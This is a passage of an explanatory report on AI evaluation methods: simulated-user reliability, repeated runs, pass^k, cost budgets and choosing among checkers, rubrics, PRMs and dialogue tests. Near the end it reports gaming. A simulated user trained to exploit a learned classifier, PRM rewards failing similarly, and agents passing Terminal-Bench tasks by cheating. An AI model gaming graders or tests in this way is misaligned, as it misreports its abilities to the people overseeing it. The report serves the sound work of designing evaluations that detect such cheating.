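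Error rates vary widely between tests. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulated user or other automatic components in fewer than 5%. The errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in 40% of τ-bench's retail conversations, and critical errors in 12%. If every critical error made the agent fail, even a perfect agent would score only 88%. In their phone-support tasks, the error rate was 16%. They attribute the lower rate to the simulated customer's tools, which let it read the phone's status and so leave it less to invent.

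Newer models also make these errors. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), an audit judged 621 of 8,115 simulated conversations (7.7%) invalid. One character, a planner who writes short messages, mentioned an average of 8.6% of its relevant needs across 19 tested assistants when GPT-6 Luna played the part. It mentioned 67.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol played it in a run with one of those assistants. Assistants tested with the two versions would therefore face very different tasks.

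*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how the simulated user affects scores by changing only that user while keeping GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o passed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point gap was the largest among the four simulated users tested, with three runs each, so the typical difference is smaller. But the largest gap is still bigger than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

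They also recruited people in four countries to play the customer on 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the American participants' attempts, close to its 50% average with simulated users on the same tasks. The differences between human and simulated results were larger on individual tasks, but partly canceled out in the average. The agent succeeded with people 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. Chance probably explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because an agent with a 30% success rate on a task has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row.

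A single simulated user also can't show which groups of users the agent serves badly. In a study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after they accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with some of them.

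The simulated customers were easier to help. They often gave their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. People also wrote short messages far more often (29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o) and were less polite. However, the human participants were also playing a part, and some may have forgotten a detail of their instructions. This would lower the agent's score, a problem that would not arise with real customers making their own requests.

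Better models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically, and prompting didn't easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

They also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker had marked as failures, and no or only partly in 33% of those it had marked as passes. The checker may have wrongly failed some of the first group, but a customer can also leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong record. These ratings are better evidence of how participants felt about the service than of whether the agent did the task.

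*SWE-Together* (2026) reports more favorable results for simulated users. Four people read pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they could barely tell the two apart, if at all. The simulated users followed records of real sessions, which may have made them more convincing. The result doesn't show that agents would have the same success rates with real and simulated users, because a conversation can look real and still be easier for the agent.

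Agents can have the same success rate with simulated users as with real ones even when the simulated users behave unrealistically. If a simulated user makes some tasks easier by revealing too much and others impossible by forgetting its goal, the two errors can cancel out. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent also fails in the same way with both. On τ²-bench, with Llama as the simulated user, a version with no added information about the user came closest to the 61% success rate with real users. With GPT and Gemini, the paper's method of modeling individual users best reproduced the types of failure.

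### Checking the conversations and repeating the runs

Evaluators can find many of these problems before they publish a score:

1. Read every split task or series of hints. The team behind *The Silent Cost of Conversation History* dropped 17 of 103 split mathematics problems because they repeated earlier material or seemed to change meaning. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the model splitting its questions sometimes invented names or put two clues in one message, so people checked every question.
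2. Read a random sample of conversations from each tested system, and count separately the simulated user's errors that helped the agent and those that hurt it.
3. Set the rule for excluding invalid conversations before seeing the scores, and report how many it removes from each system.
4. Repeat part of the test with a different model as the simulated user. Regrading saved conversations, as with *Bank-World*, can reveal grader errors but doesn't change what the simulated user said.
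5. Have people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each subject. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

Another option is to send every model the same scripted user messages, as DistressBench does. This removes variation between simulated users. But a scripted message may not fit what the model has just written, so Rein and colleagues tried 18 conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the messages to remain plausible. A script also can't test whether a model asks good questions, because the answers never change.

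Every task needs several runs because one unusual reply can change the rest of the conversation. Setting the models' temperature (how randomly they choose words) to zero doesn't solve this. Laban and colleagues set it to zero for both the tested model and the simulated user and still found a gap of about 30 points between the best and worst runs.

τ-bench and its successors report a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in k separate runs. If it passed c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed:

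pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that passes three of four runs of a task has a pass^2 of C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3/6, or 50%. Evaluators have to calculate this for each task and then average the results. For example, an agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^2 of 50%, but squaring its overall pass rate would give 25%.

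Running each task more times can't make up for having too few tasks. Suppose an agent's average chance of passing is 50%, and its chances on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 5.0 points after one run of each task and 3.6 points after four. More runs can't bring it below 3.0 points, because the choice of tasks is also a source of error. Using the same tasks for every agent removes part of that error from comparisons between agents, but any error that the simulated user makes in every run will remain.

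## What each method costs and when to use it

Every evaluation has four costs: building the test, running the model, grading the attempts and checking the grader. Some methods are expensive to build but cost almost nothing to run, so the best choice depends partly on how many models a team expects to test.

### Building the test

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how long nine computer science students took to build 369 desktop tasks. Finding the tasks took 400 hours, or about 1.1 hours each. Preparing the files and starting state took about one hour per task, and writing the checker took about two, so the checker took about as long as the other two steps combined. Dong and colleagues describe the checker as taking twice as much effort as the task, but that leaves out the time spent finding tasks. Double-checking took another 400 hours, which brought the total to about 1,800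 hours, or nearly five hours per task.

Builders also discard a lot of work. Li and colleagues started with 120 candidate tasks for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and kept 46.

Detailed rubrics take much longer to write than checkers. Each PaperBench rubric took weeks, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them to the same standard. A team planning a similar test may not find enough qualified rubric writers, even if it has the money to pay them.

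### Running the model

Running Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench cost between $3.62 per task for Hy3 and $25.77 for GPT-5.4, with an average of $10.79. These estimates use list prices from June 2026 and ignore discounts for text that a model has already processed, so actual bills may be lower. Models that cost more to run didn't reliably get better results. Grok 4.5 cost $10.95 per task and passed 13 of the 46 tasks, or about $39 per pass, while GPT-5.4 cost about $1,185 in total and passed one.

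*EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. Repeating the runs multiplies that cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

Using fewer tasks saves less when testing agents than when testing simple questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agents, the best general method is to keep only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts passed, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

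Conversations also require paying for the simulated user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 228 five-turn conversations cost between $19.74 and $45.59, depending on the tested model, or about $0.09 to $0.20 each. Across the six large models tested, the simulated user accounted for 57% of the cost and the grading model for 3%. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, conversations cost from $0.04 to $1.62. Every model made the same number of calls, so most of that difference comes from the price per token.

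A small model trained to play the user can be much cheaper. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, estimate that their model, UserLM-2.0, costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A valid conversation has to convey at least 80% of the user's task, end properly, avoid basic faults and be classified as human by at least one of three detectors of simulated text. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost gap would be smaller for a test that doesn't need human-sounding messages, because it could use more of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations.

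### Grading attempts and checking the grader

A program can usually grade an attempt for almost nothing, but hiring people to grade it is expensive. Starace and colleagues found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. Their model grader costs about $66 per attempt, or $10 for the version that grades only the code. Running the agent costs about $400 per attempt for o1.

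Dev and colleagues compared the cost of their model grader with that of people who had no special expertise, paid $60 an hour.

| Work graded | Cost with a person | Cost with GPT-4.1 | Time with a person | Time with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 school essays | $300 | $0.19 | 5 hours | 10 seconds |
| 48 biology answers | $240 | $0.16 | 4 hours | 16 seconds |

Even at a crowd-work platform's rate of $16 an hour, the model would be about 400 times cheaper. But these figures leave out the cost of checking the grader, because experts had already graded all of this work.

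Testing a model grader against experts can cost more than the grading itself. Starace and colleagues had experts grade attempts at five papers to test their grader. If each attempt took 20 hours to grade, that would be 100 hours of expert time, or $10,000 at $100 an hour. Using the model to grade one attempt at each of the benchmark's 20 papers costs $1,320.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to test a model on 100 short data-analysis problems, with five attempts at each. Every value in this table is an assumption.

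| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Labor | $100 an hour |
| Tested model, model grader and simulated user | $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written |
| Computer for the PRM | $2.50 an hour, for one hour |
| Question and solution | 500 and 4,000 tokens, with all the reasoning visible |
| Rubric | 10 items, 1,500 tokens in total, graded in one call with a 1,000-token reply |
| Dialogue | 8 user messages of 100 tokens and 8 replies of 500 tokens |
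| Simulated user's instructions | 500 tokens |
| Building, per task | 2 hours for a checker, 3 for a rubric, 2 for the simulated user's instructions |
| Setting up an existing PRM | 20 hours in total |
| Checking the grades | Two experts each review the same 50 attempts |
| Review time per attempt | 6 minutes for pass/fail, 15 for a rubric or dialogue, 30 for a PRM |

The token prices match those that *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy* lists for Claude Opus 4.6, the computer price comes from Hugging Face, and the two hours for a checker come from OSWorld. The other values are guesses. The budget includes no charge for running the checker, which grades the final answer in the dialogue. It also leaves out the cost of writing the problems, which is the same for every method.

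A single attempt costs (500 × $5 + 4,000 × $25) / 1,000,000, or about $0.10. Grading it with the rubric adds about $0.06, because the grader reads 6,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Grading each item in a separate call would raise the grading cost to about $0.26, because the grader would read the solution ten times.

In the dialogue, both models reread the conversation at every turn. The tested model reads 17,600 tokens and writes 4,000, which costs about $0.19. The simulated user reads 20,800 and writes 800, which adds $0.12.

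| Method | Building | Running | Grading | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail check | $20,000 | $51 | $0 | $1,000 | $21,051 |
| 10-item rubric | $30,000 | $51 | $28 | $2,500 | $32,579 |
| PRM | $2,000 | $51 | $3 | $5,000 | $7,054 |
| 8-turn dialogue | $40,000 | $156 | $0 | $2,500 | $42,656 |

Labor makes up more than 99% of each total. Testing a second model would cost only $51 to $156, unless its answers differ enough that experts need to recheck the grader. A team that expects to test many models can therefore justify a lot of work on the checker or rubric.

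The PRM is cheapest because someone else has already paid to train it. A team that had to collect its own step labels would pay far more. An existing PRM also may not work well outside mathematics.

The totals depend most on the building time. If the answers were whole numbers and each checker took 12 minutes to build, the building cost for pass/fail would fall from $20,000 to $2,000. With longer tasks, running costs would make up more of the total. 500 attempts would cost about $5,400 at the average cost of a Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench task, and $233,000 at PaperBench's $466 per attempt for running and grading.

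### How the methods compare

The costs in this table are for running and grading one attempt in the worked budget.

| Method | What it measures | Main error | Skill needed to build it | Cost per attempt | How easily a model in training can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail check | Whether the final result meets the requirement | Wrong results that pass, and right answers with faulty reasoning | Programming and knowledge of the task | $0.10 | Hard if the tests are thorough, hidden and protected |
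| Rubric with a model grader | How much of the work meets the criteria | Credit for confident claims and half-met criteria | Subject expertise and experience testing graders | $0.16 | Fairly easy, especially if the grader trusts the model's own report |
| PRM | Whether each step is correct or likely to lead to the right answer | Missed gaps and poor results in unfamiliar subjects | Machine learning, plus experts to label steps | $0.11 | Easy if its scores are the only reward |
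| Dialogue | Whether the model can gather information and respond to corrections | A simulated user who behaves unlike real people | Knowledge of real users and conversation design | $0.31 | Depends on the final check and how easily the simulated user gives information away |

The ratings for gaming are judgments, but Gul and colleagues' experiments show how quickly a model can exploit a learned grader. They first rewarded a simulated user for fooling a fixed classifier that distinguished real users from simulated ones. Within 75 training steps, the simulated user earned the maximum reward by writing longer messages in fewer turns. In the final evaluation, 11.3% of its conversations fooled any of the three detectors, compared with 42.0% for a version trained without this reward. Retraining the classifier every 25 steps raised the figure to 71.8%. These experiments trained simulated users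 rather than reasoning models, but PRM rewards have failed in a similar way.

Checkers also need protection against cheating. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench's professional workflow tasks, most of the credit comes from hidden tests that generate harder inputs than the visible ones, so an agent can't score well by writing the expected answers into its code. When Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, two runs still passed by cheating. Both produced unusual values for quantities the tests measured, such as speed, so recording those values can help reveal cheating.

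### Choosing a method

Five questions narrow the choice:

1. **What is the grade for?** Use a strict pass rate if people will rely on the output without checking it, and scores for each part if a developer wants to find faults. For choosing among sampled solutions, compare an ORM and a PRM on held-out problems. For training, give a good checker priority over any learned score, and keep a separate grader out of training to detect gaming.
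2. **Do parts of the task have value on their own?** If they do, give partial credit. If they don't, partial scores can still help with diagnosis, but they shouldn't decide the ranking.
3. **Can a model guess the answer?** If it can, replace multiple-choice questions with open ones, change the numbers and have an expert read some of the solutions that passed.
4. **Can anyone check the steps reliably?** Use step scores only if a program, an expert or a PRM tested on similar problems can judge the steps. Otherwise, grade the result.
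5. **Will people use the system in conversation?** If so, add a dialogue test, but keep a version with all the information in one message to show how much performance the conversation costs.

For most reasoning tests, a good default is to report a strict pass rate, a mean partial-credit score, and the share of faulty solutions in a random, hand-graded sample of passes. At 30 minutes per solution, one expert could read 50 passing solutions for $2,500 under the budget's assumptions. If none had a flaw, the true share of flawed passes would probably be below about 6%. A PRM could help choose additional solutions to read, but the estimate should come only from the random sample.

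### Comparing top models on a coding benchmark

Someone choosing between leading coding models should look first at the full-pass rate, because a patch that fixes most of a bug may be useless. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are tied, so money for improving the benchmark would be best spent on better tests and more tasks. Experts should also read a sample of each leading agent's passing patches, because the current tests accept many wrong ones. Partial credit for unfinished patches would add little, though a graded score can help on tasks with a measurable result, such as a program's speed.

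Agents that pass equally often can differ in cost. Dong and colleagues found that four agents tied on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had median costs from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. The cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token, so buyers should compare the cost of whole runs. The evaluation organization METR (2026) says the usual way to report most evaluations is to compare agents' scores at the same level of spending.

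Cost and quality should remain separate scores. When Dong and colleagues combined them on ALE-Bench, changing the weight on cost reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighboring pairs. A company that runs thousands of jobs a day will care more about cost than one that runs ten, so no single weight suits both.

### An early warning of a dangerous capability

Evaluators testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack should report the average number of steps completed, the best attempt and the number of complete attacks, as AISI does for its simulations.

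The spending limit matters more here than in most tests because a low limit can make a capable model look harmless. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, tracks spending throughout each run, so evaluators can calculate the success rate at any lower limit without rerunning the agent. The agents don't know their budget, so they can't adapt to it. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit, that is a reason to raise the limit before drawing reassuring conclusions.

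High token limits are expensive. At the worked budget's price for reading text, one attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost about $500, so ten would cost about $5,000 before any discounts.

When a model keeps stalling at the same step, evaluators could complete that step and restart the model from there. If the model then finishes the attack, someone who can do that one step might be able to use it for the rest. Expert review is also most useful around these steps.

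### A mathematics tutor

An AI tutor should be tested in dialogue because its job includes finding out what a pupil has misunderstood. The final answer is a poor measure, since the tutor could get full marks by giving it away. A rubric could instead grade whether the tutor identified the pupil's mistake, gave a hint that revealed neither too little nor too much, and checked that the pupil understood. A tutor that teaches a false step should score zero.

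The tutor's own explanations also need step-by-step checking, because pupils may copy the method as well as the answer. A PRM trained on mathematics could flag doubtful steps for a teacher to read. It should score whether each step is correct, rather than whether the tutor could still reach the right answer from there, since a wrong explanation does harm even if the final answer is right.

The simulated pupil is the weakest part of this test. Gul and colleagues found that real people revealed 56% of their task in the first message to a chatbot, while two general-purpose models playing users revealed 70% to 77%. A simulated pupil that explains its confusion this readily would make tutoring look too easy. UserLM-2.0 behaved more like real users overall, but the share of its conversations that were valid fell from 91% for tasks with one piece of information to 13% for tasks with seven. Its developers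 trained it on general chatbot conversations, so it may not behave like a child learning algebra.

Pupils also differ in what they know, and a tutoring test could vary its simulated pupils' knowledge, just as Barres and colleagues gave some of their simulated phone customers more technical knowledge than others. Developers can then compare the simulated conversations with real ones. SimulatorArena, one of the datasets used in *CUEing User Simulators*, includes 450 conversations in which people worked on mathematics with an AI system.

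Even a realistic simulated pupil can't show whether a child would learn, because the model playing the pupil may already know how to solve the problem and get it right whatever the tutor writes. Before relying on the tutor, developers should test real pupils on a new problem, without help, before and after a lesson, and compare their improvement with that of pupils taught another way.
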